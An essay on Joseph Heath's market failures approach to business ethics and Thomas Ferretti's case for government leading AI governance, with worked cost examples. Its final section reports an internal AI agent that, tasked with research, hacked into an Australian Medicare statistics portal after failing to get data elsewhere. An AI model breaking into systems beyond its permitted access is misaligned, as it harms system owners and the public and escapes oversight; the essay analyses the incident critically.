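# Thomas Ferretti and the market failures approach to the duties of technology firms

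## How does the market failures approach derive the duties of firms?

Thomas Ferretti is a philosopher who works on the ethics of business and artificial intelligence (AI). He is a Senior Lecturer in Ethics and Sustainable Business at the University of Greenwich, according to the university's staff page *Dr Thomas Ferretti*. He defends what he calls an institutionalist approach, in which governments should set and enforce the rules for AI, and firms should obey those rules and help to build them where they are missing.

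Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, also starts from an institution, in his case the competitive market. In his view, firms may seek profit but must not create or exploit market failures, even where the law allows it. He named this theory in *A Market Failures Approach to Business Ethics* (2004) and collected his later essays on it in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). In *On the Origin, Content, and Relevance of the Market Failures Approach* (2019), Moriarty traces the core idea to Christopher McMahon, who wrote in 1981 of an "implicit morality of the market", and argues that the two views are fundamentally the same.

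### Efficient markets and how they fail

A state of affairs is Pareto-efficient when no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. This standard measures waste and ignores fairness, so a situation in which one person owns almost everything may still be Pareto-efficient if any transfer would make that person worse off.

Perfect competition is an economist's model of a market without friction. No buyer or seller is large enough to move the price, everyone knows all the relevant facts about the goods, rival firms sell identical products, labour and capital move freely, and nothing stops a firm from entering or leaving the market. Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), also stresses that there must be no externalities, which are costs or benefits of a transaction that fall on people who are not party to it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Gerard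 Debreu proved in 1954 that a perfectly competitive market in equilibrium is Pareto-efficient, a result now known as the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. Roughly, people keep trading until no remaining trade would benefit both sides, and because prices cover every cost, no trade imposes costs on anyone outside it.

Real markets never meet these conditions. A market failure is a condition under which exchange does not reach an efficient result. Externalities are one source of market failure. Market power is another, because a monopolist can restrict supply to keep the price high, leaving some people without the good even though they would have paid more than it cost to produce. A third is information asymmetry, in which one side knows something relevant that the other cannot readily find out. Buyers then pay full price for defective goods, or avoid sound goods because they suspect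 defects.

Suppose a firm makes a product for £8 and sells it for £10 to a buyer who values it at £11. The buyer gains £1 and the firm £2, so together they are £3 better off. But production also causes pollution that costs a neighbour £5. This cost is an externality, and it means that each sale leaves society £2 poorer. If the firm had to bear the £5 itself, the product would cost £13 to make, which is more than the buyer would pay, so the sale would not happen.

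Stopping the sale is not strictly a Pareto improvement, because the buyer and the firm lose their £3. Adding up gains and losses is part of a looser standard, Kaldor-Hicks efficiency. As Rauterberg explains in *The Corporation's Place in Society* (2016), a change meets this standard if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. If the winners actually pay that compensation, the change is also a Pareto improvement. Suppose the neighbour offered £4 to prevent the sale, £1.50 to the buyer and £2.50 to the firm. The buyer and the firm would each be 50p better off than with the sale, and the neighbour £1 better off, so all three would prefer this outcome to the one the market produced. Moriarty observes that Heath appeals to Pareto but often means something closer to Kaldor-Hicks. This is hard to avoid because almost no rule benefits everyone, and Rauterberg points out that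 even a law against fraud makes con artists worse off.

### From the case for profit to the limits on it

Heath begins with an odd feature of competition. Two shops selling the same goods would both do well to keep their prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other, and when both do, both earn less. Much of everyday morality exists to keep people out of situations like this, but antitrust law keeps the shops in one by forbidding them to agree on a price. Society has reason to set up this competition only because outsiders benefit. Buyers pay less, and the resulting prices carry information about scarcity, without which nobody could plan production sensibly. For Heath, this is the case for letting firms pursue profit.

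Under the market failures approach, firms may seek profit only in ways that benefit the public. A firm can win customers by making something better or cheaper, but also by hiding defects or shifting its costs onto third parties, and then its profit doesn't show that the public has gained. Heath gives the example of Hungarian paprika. In 1994, shortly after food production was privatised, doctors and scientists traced an epidemic of lead poisoning to manufacturers who had been grinding old paint into the spice to improve its colour. Competition made the problem worse by putting honest producers under pressure to do the same. On this account, regulation exists to block such strategies and limit competition to strategies that benefit the public.

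No legislature closes off every way of profiting from market failures. Regulators lack information, enforcement can cost more than it saves, and sometimes lawmakers have not yet addressed the problem. For example, a company may advertise a food as "now fat free" although it never contained any fat. The claim is true, and a ban on all such claims would be hard to draft, but it sells the product only by exploiting what shoppers do not know. Heath argues that when no rule forbids such a practice, the consideration that would have supported one applies directly to the firm. In his 2014 book, he writes that an ethical firm should behave "as though market conditions were perfectly competitive", a phrase quoted by one of the book's critics, Safarlou (2021), in *How (Not) to Connect Ethics and Economics*.

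Firms therefore have beyond-compliance duties, which are moral duties that go further than obeying the law. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Professionalism, Agency, and Market Failures*, roughly summarizes them by saying that managers must obey the laws that exist and, as a matter of morality alone, the laws that should exist. He warns against taking this literally, because whether a law should exist depends partly on the cost of enforcing it. A ban on slogans that mislead without being false might cost more in inspectors and lawsuits than it saves, but a firm can avoid such slogans without needing either. The ideal regulator in Heath's argument is therefore best understood as having full information and no enforcement costs.

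Even if efficiency justifies markets, it does not follow that people who trade in them must protect it. Von Kriegstein supplies a principle that connects the two: people who act within a justifiable institution ought to act in ways compatible with its justification. On Heath's account, managers may still think only of profit, as long as the strategies they choose are consistent with the purpose of the market. Similarly, a skater may try to beat a rival by practising harder, but not by sending someone to injure her.

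Heath's position lies between two older views, shareholder primacy and stakeholder theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* describes the first as the view that managers should run a firm in the best interests of its shareholders, and the second as the view that they should balance the interests of everyone with a stake in it, such as employees, customers and suppliers. Heath agrees with shareholder theorists about whom managers serve, but disagrees with Milton Friedman, their best-known advocate, about how they may pursue profit. Friedman ruled out deception but not pollution. Heath finds this distinction arbitrary because deception and pollution both yield profit from a departure from perfect competition. He objects to stakeholder theory because he thinks nobody can owe loyalty to the other side of a transaction and still compete. In the £11 case, a stakeholder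 theorist would have the manager weigh the neighbour's £5 against everyone else's interests. Heath holds that the manager owes the neighbour no loyalty, but that the firm still may not earn its £2 by leaving the neighbour with a £5 loss.

This applies to firms' dealings in the market. Heath expects much more restraint inside the firm, where managers have power over subordinates and no price mechanism constrains them.

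### Heath's list of duties

The 2007 essay contains five imperatives, the first four of which Heath models on good sportsmanship:

1. Do not exploit market failure. The main offences are taking advantage of externalities, information asymmetries and market power.
2. Do not cheat. Firms owe respect to the letter and spirit of regulation even when nobody can enforce it, or when the fine is smaller than the gain.
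3. Do not game the rules. Heath has in mind the search for loopholes, including "creative" accounting.
4. Take the high road. A rival's misconduct does not license one's own.
5. Do not oppose rule changes whose goal is to correct a market failure.

The last duty has no close parallel in sport. Heath's examples are the oil industry's fight against the ban on leaded petrol and American carmakers' lobbying against mandatory seat belts, safety glass and catalytic converters. He calls such conduct "doubly unethical" because the firms first exploited a market failure and then spent money to entrench it. As he words it, the duty depends on a rule's goal, not its quality. That looks too strong, since a rule with the right goal can still do more harm than good. A sensible reading would let a firm argue for a better remedy but not for leaving the failure in place.

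The 2014 book has a longer list that is closer to the economics, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* reproduces part of it. According to this list, firms should minimise negative externalities and reduce information asymmetries. They should not erect barriers to entry, seek tariffs or other protection, or oppose corrective regulation.

These demands are severe. Moriarty notes that a hedge fund manager would have to tell potential buyers everything she knows about a company's finances before selling its stock. Heath concedes that competitive pressure would probably keep any corporation from honouring all five imperatives in the near term. He adds that this pressure may excuse a breach but does not make it permissible. Rauterberg, who admires the theory, thinks it "plainly utopian" as a guide for managers who suffer in the market for every ethical act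 that cuts into profit. His objection concerns the theory's chances of being followed and does not challenge the derivation.

### Why the duties bind managers

Heath first presented the duties as a professional ethic for managers, comparable to that of doctors or lawyers. Von Kriegstein accepts the duties but doubts that they can be derived from a professional ethic. On Heath's own account, professions arise where clients cannot judge the work done for them and have to trust whoever does it. Shareholders are in that position towards managers, which explains why managers owe them loyalty but not why managers should give up profit for the sake of the public, which did not hire them. Another defender of the approach, Eric Brown, had suggested that anyone who manages a firm in a market is implicitly committed to the market's efficiency. Von Kriegstein replies that managers see their job as helping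 their company to compete, and that the market works only if they do. Similarly, footballers would probably play a duller match if they aimed to entertain the crowd instead of to win.

His own answer is that the duties fall on shareholders, whose self-interest the market is supposed to turn to public benefit. Managers inherit these duties as the shareholders' agents, under what the business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster called the *nemo dat* principle, which says that nobody may hire another person to do what it would be wrong to do oneself. A manager who pollutes for profit therefore cannot plead loyalty to the owners, because a loyal agent would not compromise them morally.

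The repair depends on treating the company as its shareholders' instrument. Von Kriegstein acknowledges that this is controversial, since some regard the corporation as a separate party with its own interests. A simpler option, which he mentions in a note, is to drop the appeal to professions and apply the duties to everyone who takes part in market transactions. Heath has since moved in that direction. Mejia and Mass (2024), discussing his *Ethics for Capitalists* (2023), describe a shift from professional managers to any economic actor. Dropping the appeal to professions seems the better answer, because the argument from the purpose of markets doesn't depend on anyone's profession or on a theory of who owns the firm.

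### Duties from an impossible model

Safarlou objects to the model itself, because no real market could satisfy the conditions of perfect competition. Heath admits that without some pollution there would be no economy. Safarlou argues that a moral act has to be one that the agent can choose from a set of alternatives, but a duty derived from the model would require the impossible. He compares the firm to someone told to draw a mathematically perfect circle with a pair of compasses. Heath may answer that the circle need only be good enough, but he must then say for what purpose. Safarlou thinks any such purpose would come from outside the model, so the approach would rest on the general morality that Heath had hoped to do without.

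The £11 product can illustrate a reply. Perfect competition excludes costs that the people who cause them do not pay, but not pollution as such. The wrong that Heath describes is an "uncompensated displacement of costs". Suppose a filter adds £1 to the cost of each unit and cuts the neighbour's loss from £5 to £1. The product now costs society £10 in all and is worth £11 to the buyer. At any price between those two figures, the firm can compensate the neighbour and still make a profit. A second filter that cost £2 and removed the last £1 of damage would be a waste, because it would cost more than the damage it removed. Within the theory, "good enough" therefore means reducing the harm for as long as doing so costs less than the harm it prevents. Firms will often misjudge the sums, but they are not required to do the impossible.

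Safarlou is right that the model alone cannot establish that efficiency is worth pursuing. We also need a moral premise about what markets are for. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews similarly suspects that Heath relies on hidden values he has not defended when he describes people as "better off".

Heath and McMahon both acknowledge a harder problem from economics. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's 1956 theorem of the second best shows that once one condition of perfect competition fails, satisfying the others need not bring a market closer to efficiency and can take it further away. Suppose the polluting firm had joined a cartel that fixed the price at £12. The buyer would not have bought, and society would have avoided the £2 loss. Price-fixing breaches one of Heath's duties, but here it would do good because pollution is already distorting the market. McMahon concluded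 that his imperatives had only indirect relevance to most actual business, and Moriarty agrees.

Heath's response is to work from the bottom up, examining the particular market and the gains and losses that a practice brings. He calls his remarks on how to do this "clearly unsatisfactory", though he thinks the research promising. With this method, the conditions of perfect competition become, in the words of the 2007 essay, "only guidelines", so a manager can no longer derive duties directly from the model. Heath's method still supports clear duties in plainer cases, such as that of a seller who conceals a dangerous defect, where the loss is large and no offsetting benefit is apparent.

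### Too strict or too selective

Leffler (2024), in *Market failures and moral failures*, argues that Heath faces a dilemma. On an orthodox reading, the approach forbids firms to profit from market failures because doing so impedes efficiency, but it then condemns many legitimate profits. On a moralised reading, it also includes other considerations, but then nobody has shown why firms should follow only this limited set of norms when everyone has a general reason to mitigate what Leffler calls "the moral horror of the world".

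Two of von Kriegstein's cases help answer the charge that the approach is too strict. A patent holder charges monopoly prices, but the state grants the monopoly deliberately, to encourage costly innovation that might otherwise attract too little investment. A new firm that slightly undercuts an industry's inflated prices profits from weak competition while helping to end it. Von Kriegstein concludes that the slogan against profiting from market failure needs refinement, and reports that Heath has come to see it as somewhat misleading. A better rule would forbid practices that, taken generally, leave the market less efficient than it would be if firms refrained. This rule permits both cases. It also answers a worry raised in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that Heath must condemn firms whose activities benefit bystanders. The rule permits those activities because the market would be no more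 efficient if they stopped. It is less clear whether the rule permits every innocent profit. The only café in a railway station, for example, has some market power and charges accordingly, but few people would call its owner unethical.

The charge of arbitrariness is harder to dismiss. Heath claims only that the efficiency imperatives are "pretty much all there is to business ethics" where market transactions are concerned. He can say that these norms come from whatever justifies the licence to compete, and that relieving suffering and distributing wealth fairly are tasks for governments and for people in their other roles. This selection is principled, but it assumes that somebody is carrying out those other tasks. Where nobody is, the theory has little to offer the people who lose out, because it revolves entirely around Pareto efficiency, as Endörfer and Larue note in *What's the Point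 of Efficiency?* (2022). Abraham Singer has therefore proposed that firms must heed "justice failures", cases in which institutions fail to secure justice, as well as market failures. McMahon had already allowed ordinary morality to override efficiency in some cases, so that an employer might owe workers warning of layoffs even where instant dismissal would be cheaper. Anyone who follows him escapes the charge of narrowness, but has to say which parts of ordinary morality bind a firm in competition.

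## Why does Ferretti give government the first responsibility for AI ethics?

Heath can keep fairness out of business ethics because he expects governments to look after it. In *An institutionalist approach to AI ethics*, Ferretti (2021) argues that governments should do so for AI because they are in principle, "if not yet in practice", the best instruments for making its development ethical. He therefore prefers hard regulation, meaning binding legal rules that a public authority enforces, to self-regulation, in which a firm or industry sets and enforces its own rules. Ferretti summarised the article in *Public-private collaboration in the governance of AI*, a post on the political philosophy blog Justice Everywhere.

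### The division of moral labour

Ferretti starts from the American philosopher John Rawls's idea that principles of justice apply primarily to the basic structure of society, which is the way its main institutions together shape people's rights and opportunities. Individuals and firms have the more modest duty to support just institutions and follow the rules, for instance by voting, paying taxes and stopping at red lights. Otherwise they may do as they see fit. Philosophers call this split of duties between public institutions and private persons and firms a division of moral labour.

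Rawls thought the division necessary because fair dealings between individuals can together produce an unfair society. Suppose thousands of employers each replace a few clerks with software, after proper notice and for good business reasons. No employer has cheated anyone, but together they may leave a region without work, and none could have prevented it alone. Rawls wanted institutions such as the tax system to correct these accumulated effects. Private people could then go about their lives knowing that elsewhere "the necessary corrections to preserve background justice are being made".

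Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher in the same tradition, describes the division as "a strategy for accommodating diverse values". People care about justice, but also about their families, friends and projects, and they would have little room for those if they had to test every decision for its effect on social equality.

Rawls and Scheffler explain why firms may leave justice to institutions. Ferretti adds that firms would do the job of those institutions badly, because they lack legitimacy, cannot guarantee compliance and cannot coordinate.

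### Legitimacy: who decides what Facebook removes?

Facebook uses neural networks to check every post and picture for terrorist propaganda, fake news, harassment and hate speech, and to decide whether to take it down. Almost everyone agrees that Facebook should remove terrorist propaganda. But people who agree that hate speech is wrong may still disagree about whether mocking a religion counts as hate speech.

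Ferretti argues that when citizens disagree about justice, a rule that binds them all must come from a procedure that even the losing side can accept. Democratic governments have such procedures, and they can also offer more publicity, transparency and accountability than a private company. Facebook amplifies or suppresses speech on an enormous scale without any comparable procedure. Ferretti concludes that Facebook's principles of moderation "should perhaps" come from a legitimate process.

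The argument applies even if Facebook chooses good rules. The Blog of the APA's *Digital Technology's Democratic Deficits* (2020) distinguishes justice, which concerns what the rules should be, from legitimacy, which concerns who makes them. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that automated filters would focus on illegal and high-severity violations, and that Meta would act on lesser ones only after someone reported them (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Whether this was good or bad for free speech, one company changed the rules for billions of people who had no vote on them.

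Meta has tried to provide part of the missing procedure through its Oversight Board, a quasi-judicial body that hears users' appeals. In its first three years, the Board received over 2.5 million appeals and took up 67 cases, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Brief Overview of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*. That is about one case for every 37,000 appeals. A few rulings can guide many later decisions, as in a supreme court, but the Board is not accountable to voters.

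One worry is that governments are especially unfit to decide what people may say. Free speech protects minorities from majorities, even when the majority has voted fairly. Politicians also put pressure on platforms outside any legal process. *Actually Existing Platform Self-Constraint Up to a Point* discusses political threats based on false claims of bias in Meta's moderation, and suggests that a trusted Oversight Board could help shield the company from them.

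In *The Ethics of Social Media*, Howard (2024) raises a different objection. He argues that platforms have their own moral duty to moderate, and an especially stringent duty not to amplify wrongful speech, because amplifying it makes them complicit. He denies that this is objectionable private censorship. If he is right, Facebook cannot excuse inaction by pointing to a lack of legislation. But a duty to remove hate speech doesn't settle who should define it, so Ferretti could accept Howard's view of the duty and still want a public procedure for deciding contested cases.

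Under current law, some governments have more influence over moderation than others. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives platforms broad immunity for what their users post and, as the Prindle Institute explains, allows them to remove material in good faith. The majority opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about laws in Texas and Florida, treated a platform's curation of its feed as expression protected by the First Amendment. American legislators would therefore struggle to write Facebook's rules on lawful speech.

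The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, divides responsibility for online content between governments and platforms. National and EU law define illegal content, and platforms may set their own terms for the rest. But they must give users reasons for removing a post and let them appeal, and the largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to address illegal content and protect children, and the regulator Ofcom enforces these duties.

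The European model suggests a more defensible version of Ferretti's argument. A legislature can decide how Facebook must explain and review its decisions without deciding which lawful opinions Facebook must remove. This version leaves Facebook considerable discretion, so it only partly meets the demand for legitimacy, but it gives politicians less power to suppress their critics.

### Stable compliance: why a privacy policy is not enough

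Ferretti's premise is that people should be able to rely on the protections that justice requires. A voluntary privacy policy protects users only as long as the firm chooses to keep it, and the firm cannot compel its rivals or its future managers to follow it. Governments can compel every firm to comply. Ferretti also thinks public coercion is safer than private coercion, presumably because courts and elections constrain governments.

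In another post for Justice Everywhere, *Is Ethics Really Good for Business?* (2022), Ferretti responds to an argument many executives would make, that they have good commercial reasons to behave well. He discusses a 2018 McKinsey study in which companies in the top quarter for gender or ethnic diversity among executives were 15 to 35 per cent more likely than those in the bottom quarter to beat their industry's median profitability. Companies that were already doing well may have had more money to spend on diversity, so the finding does not show that diversity caused the profits. It is also compatible with some diverse companies doing badly and some uniform ones doing well.

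He adds that a firm with purely commercial reasons for good conduct will stop improving its conduct once the next improvement costs more than it brings in. At that point ethics and profit conflict, and competition limits how much profit the firm can afford to give up. Ferretti still thinks executives should prevent fraud and protect the environment because it is right, but he argues that the public cannot rely on business incentives to make them do it.

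The same reasoning applies to privacy. Suppose several rival apps each earn £10 a year per user if they track people across the internet, and £8 if they do not. An app that stops tracking on its own has £2 less per user to spend on new features and advertising, and may lose users to rivals that keep tracking. A law against tracking removes this disadvantage because it applies to all of them.

But the law has to make tracking unprofitable. If the regulator catches only one offender in ten, that takes a fine of more than £20 per user. *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* points out that complying is arguably unfair to honest businesses when their competitors ignore the law with impunity or treat light penalties as a cost of doing business. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the maximum fine for a large company is 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, which in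 this example is only 40p per user. Regulators can also order a company to stop processing the data, which would matter more here than the fine.

*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) objects more generally that people who want AI regulation often list the failings of companies and then assume, without showing it, that governments would do better. Self-regulation sometimes works, especially when users can see an improvement and it matches what the public expects. For example, a company has good reason to fix a chatbot that insults customers. Self-regulation is much less likely to work for privacy, because users rarely know who has bought their data and cannot easily reward a firm that declined to sell it. The objection therefore weakens any blanket preference for government but does little to weaken Ferretti's argument about privacy.

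The record of voluntary codes also gives Ferretti some support. Maclure and Morin-Martel (2025), in *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn*, observe that public bodies, companies and charities have adopted many non-binding codes, which seem not to have improved practice inside AI organisations. They too call for binding law, but combine it with changes to how organisations make decisions. The combination is sensible because a regulator cannot watch every choice engineers make.

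### Coordination: who shares out the gains from AI?

AI may raise productivity and put people out of work. Ferretti argues that governments can best handle these distributive effects because they can centralise information and coordinate the response. He thinks private efforts with less effective means would at best delay justice and at worst sustain injustice.

Suppose ten firms in one town each replace 100 clerks with AI. All ten want to do the right thing, so they pay to retrain their former staff. Each sees that local law firms have 300 vacancies for paralegals and trains its 100 people for those jobs. This leaves 700 of the town's 1,000 new paralegals without a job. A public employment service that knew about all ten programmes could have spread people across several occupations. It could also draw on taxes from the company that sold the AI, which may have made the largest profit without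 dismissing anyone in the town.

Nobody in this example is selfish. In *If men were angels, no government would be necessary*, Hughes (2015) argues more generally, against the remark by the American founder James Madison that supplies the title, that even people of excellent character would need laws, and a government to make them, to live together successfully. The coordination argument therefore applies even in an industry full of conscientious firms, whereas the privacy argument depends largely on the temptation to cheat.

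AI companies, however, often know more than officials about what their systems can do, and Ferretti wants them to share that knowledge with lawmakers. Problems that cross borders are harder to solve. If a Californian company's software displaces call-centre workers in Manila, the United States can tax much of the profit while the Philippines has to support the unemployed, and no public authority governs both countries. The argument therefore supports giving responsibility to an authority with jurisdiction everywhere the problem occurs, which a national government may not have.

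Giving government the first responsibility for justice is compatible with large changes in how firms are owned and managed, because coordination can involve more than redistributing money after firms have earned it. According to his University of Greenwich profile, Ferretti has been working on the case for policies that promote worker cooperatives. In his 2020 article on the platform economy, he asks whether to mitigate its distributive effects or to change the organisations that run it.

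### Objections to dividing the labour

Liam Murphy, a legal philosopher, rejected the division in 1999, denying that justice requires one set of fundamental principles for institutions and another for people. In his view, institutions are tools people use to carry out duties they have anyway. He saw no reason of principle for a rich person in an unjust society to campaign for a better tax system if giving money to the poor would do more good.

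Onora O'Neill argued in 2001 that responsibility for justice must depend on what agents can do. States are usually the primary agents of justice because they can assign tasks to everyone else. But some states are too weak to do this, and others are unjust. A multinational company may then have capacities that the local government lacks.

Ferretti mentions both critics in the Justice Everywhere summary and replies that his three arguments remain convincing. This reply has some force against Murphy. Ferretti's arguments mostly concern which means work best, so a follower of Murphy could accept them and agree that an AI firm should normally support legislation. The two views conflict when direct action would do more good. Suppose a firm could spend £1 million on helping 200 displaced workers now, or on promoting a law that would help 5,000 but has only a 2 per cent chance of passing. The law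 would help 100 people on average, so by Murphy's reasoning the firm should help the workers. Ferretti would still give priority to the law as long as that route remained open. Efficiency alone cannot justify this, so he would have to appeal to legitimacy or to the value of a protection that outlasts the firm's goodwill.

Ferretti largely concedes O'Neill's point. He accepts that firms should take on more responsibility when governments are unfair, absent or ineffective, though they should try to improve public institutions before relying on their own rules. His claim is about what governments can do in principle. The concession is substantial for AI, because the technology often changes faster than the law.

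In *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor*, Lechterman asks whether the institutional division of labour can survive AI. Some people now argue that the most widely used AI models must themselves promote equality, or that developers must include the public in training them. On the traditional view, a technology is not part of the basic structure, and a company that takes on such tasks may be privatising public responsibilities. Lechterman thinks the division needs "at best, a major upgrade".

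Much depends on whether AI is becoming part of the basic structure. If most employers in a country screened applicants with the same model, its effect on opportunity would be more like that of a school system than that of one firm's hiring policy. This would strengthen the case for public control without entitling the developer to decide what counts as a fair opportunity. Ferretti could therefore accept that AI is becoming part of the basic structure, and he seems to lean this way in two 2024 talks entitled "Value alignment without institutional change cannot prevent the societal risks of AI".

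### Efficiency, justice and the place of the firm

Heath also relies on a division of labour, and Singer (2016), in *Justice Failure*, traces its economic basis to the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics. According to this theorem, a competitive market can reach any Pareto-efficient allocation, under certain assumptions, if the government first redistributes what people start with. An economy could therefore leave efficiency to markets and equality to taxes and transfers.

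Heath derives the duties of firms from efficiency, while Ferretti is concerned with justice, including who can justly make the rules. Ferretti also asks for efficiency, but he means that society should put its principles into practice without wasted effort or failures of coordination, not that markets should be Pareto efficient.

Ferretti and Heath also differ over what a firm may decide for itself. Where no law applies, Heath asks managers to follow the rule that an ideal regulator would have made. Ferretti's legitimacy argument gives reason to doubt this approach wherever people disagree about the rule. A manager can estimate how much pollution harms the neighbours, but cannot use such an estimate to decide whether a joke about religion is hate speech. Heath partly avoids the difficulty by limiting firms' duties to efficiency, since fewer people object to reducing waste than to somebody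 else's idea of fairness.

There is little evidence that Ferretti takes his view from Heath. He held a postdoctoral fellowship in 2016–18 at the London School of Economics and the University of Toronto, where Heath teaches, but he names Rawls and Scheffler, not Heath, in both the article's abstract and the blog summary. None of the publications on his Greenwich profile has "market failures" in its title.

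Singer's own argument brings the two approaches closer together. Heath gives firms extra duties because real markets fall short of the ideal. Singer replies that real welfare states fall short too, so anyone who takes market failure seriously should be just as concerned about justice failure. In his view, managers should avoid profiting from structural inequalities or making them worse and, more idealistically, help redress them.

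Suppose an AI company hires people to label images in a country without a social safety net. Many employers compete for workers, everyone understands the contract, and it harms nobody else. Wages are still very low because the workers would otherwise go hungry. On Heath's approach, there is no market failure for the company to exploit, but on Singer's view, the company is profiting from a failure of the state.

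Singer's duties may be expensive. A company that pays well above the market wage may hire fewer people, and some of those it doesn't hire would gladly have worked for less. The philosopher Charlie Blunden examines this trade-off and describes a hybrid theory in which managers have duties of equality only where these cause no loss of efficiency. A company choosing between two equally productive sites might then have to prefer the poorer town, but it would not have to raise wages if that meant less useful work got done. The hybrid keeps Heath's economics. Its weakness is that it requires least of firms where reducing inequality would reduce efficiency, and those may be the cases that matter most to people who are badly off.

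Ferretti is closer to Singer than to Blunden. He uses the term "justice failure", and he does not limit duties of justice to cases where fulfilling them requires no sacrifice. But Singer asks managers to stop profiting from inequality, while Ferretti first wants them to help repair the institutions that allow it. The labelling company's priority would be to support a minimum wage that also applied to its competitors.

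## What do technology firms owe to people they harm or leave uninformed?

Information asymmetries and externalities are the two of Heath's market failures that matter most in digital markets. Users cannot see what a company does with their data, and software can harm people who never chose to use it. Ferretti bases his case for privacy law on stable compliance rather than market failure, so the worked example below applies Heath's approach and is not Ferretti's own analysis.

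### Data protection that users cannot see

An app company could protect each user's data properly for £3 a year. The protection is worth £5 to the user, so providing it would leave society £2 better off. But the user cannot check whether the company has done the work, so pays nothing extra for it. A careful company loses £3 per user, and rivals that save the money can undercut it. If every company skips the protection, society forgoes the £2 gain, even though any price between £3 and £5 for the protection would have left both sides better off.

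The obvious remedy, disclosure, is unreliable because a careless company can copy a careful company's privacy statement for almost nothing. If users believed such statements and paid £4 extra, the careful company would earn £1 per user and the liar £4. As with the tracking apps, lying would be more profitable unless the expected penalty exceeded the amount saved, here £3. Even honest disclosure takes time to read. Spending ten minutes on a privacy policy would cancel the whole £2 gain for someone who values an hour at £12.

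With a verified standard, an independent auditor checks the company's systems and lets it display a label. If the audit costs 50p per user and the company charges £4 extra, the company gains 50p and the user £1. A £100,000 audit costs 10p per user for a company with a million users, but £2 per user for one with 50,000, which again cancels the gain. The label could therefore work well for a large platform and keep out its smaller competitors. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient if the companies they check pay them.

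A legal minimum would require every company to spend the £3, so none could undercut the careful one. Even if companies passed on the whole cost, users would gain £2 each, less the cost of enforcement, without having to read or verify anything. But people value protection differently. If half of users valued it at £5 and half at £2, the law would give the first group £2 each and cost the second £1 each, an average gain of 50p. The label would produce an average gain of 75p, because only people who wanted the protection would pay for it. A regulator concerned only with efficiency might then prefer the label.

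Ferretti would still have reason to prefer the law, because his case for reliable protection does not depend on what people are willing to pay. Some users may be willing to pay just £2 for their privacy only because they are poor, so a calculation based on willingness to pay can understate how much privacy matters to them.

Until there is a label or a law, Heath's approach forbids the company to imply protection that it doesn't provide, or to lobby against either remedy. It also seems to require the company to protect the data at a loss, since a fully informed regulator would order any protection that cost £3 and was worth £5. Competitive pressure may excuse a small company that would fail if it did this, but it is a poor excuse for a dominant platform with large profits. The duty to reduce the information asymmetry is easier to fulfil because, in the example, paying for an audit turns a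 loss of £3 into a profit of 50p.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government website. An agent is a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, had the task of researching medical spending. On 19 June, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI later reported that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that it had reached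 patient-level records, personal information or passwords.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications of the breach "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The works by Heath and Ferretti discussed here predate the breach, so this section applies their ideas to it.

OpenAI was running the agent for its own purposes, during what its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes as internal training and evaluation. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, had no part in that exercise, but its staff had to investigate the report, work on repairs and continue their analysis overnight. The expense to Australian taxpayers and the risk to patients, whose records apparently no agent saw, are externalities.

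Organisations that pay security testers to break into their systems choose the testers, set limits on what they may touch, and hear the results promptly. Services Australia had none of these protections when OpenAI found a hole that criminals might have used, which weakens the claim that OpenAI did the agency a favour. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, but did not email the agency until 10 September. For those 29 days, OpenAI knew about a weakness that the agency did not know it had to repair. If the chance of a criminal finding the hole was one in a thousand each day, and a serious theft would have cost A$10 million, each day of delay carried an expected cost of about A$10,000, while sending an email would have cost almost nothing.

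OpenAI's silence toward Services Australia matters because it made the externality worse. An agency that doesn't know about an intrusion cannot limit the damage or ask for compensation. The silence did not strictly exploit an information asymmetry, because OpenAI was not selling anything to the agency.

Under Heath's approach, OpenAI therefore has duties both before and after such a breach. Beforehand, it should take every precaution that costs less than the harm it can expect to prevent, so it should put tighter limits on an agent with fewer safeguards. Afterwards, it should tell the victim quickly, through a channel that someone monitors. OpenAI emailed an address for public tip-offs, and nobody at the agency saw the message for almost 36 hours.

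OpenAI should also pay for the costs it has shifted onto others. In late September, the company apologised and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), committed funding to improve cyber defences and set up a local response task force. Better defences may be worth more to Australia than a refund. By Heath's standard, though, the contribution has to be large enough to cover what the breach cost the public, and good publicity for OpenAI doesn't count towards it.

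Heath's duty not to oppose corrective regulation matters here because Australia is now writing rules for AI companies. In November, the government announced a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presents the plan as a response to the breach. A government review suggested a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that they only ask officials to consider reporting deadlines and create no new duty. At a press conference, a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically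 broken the law, and he did not answer directly.

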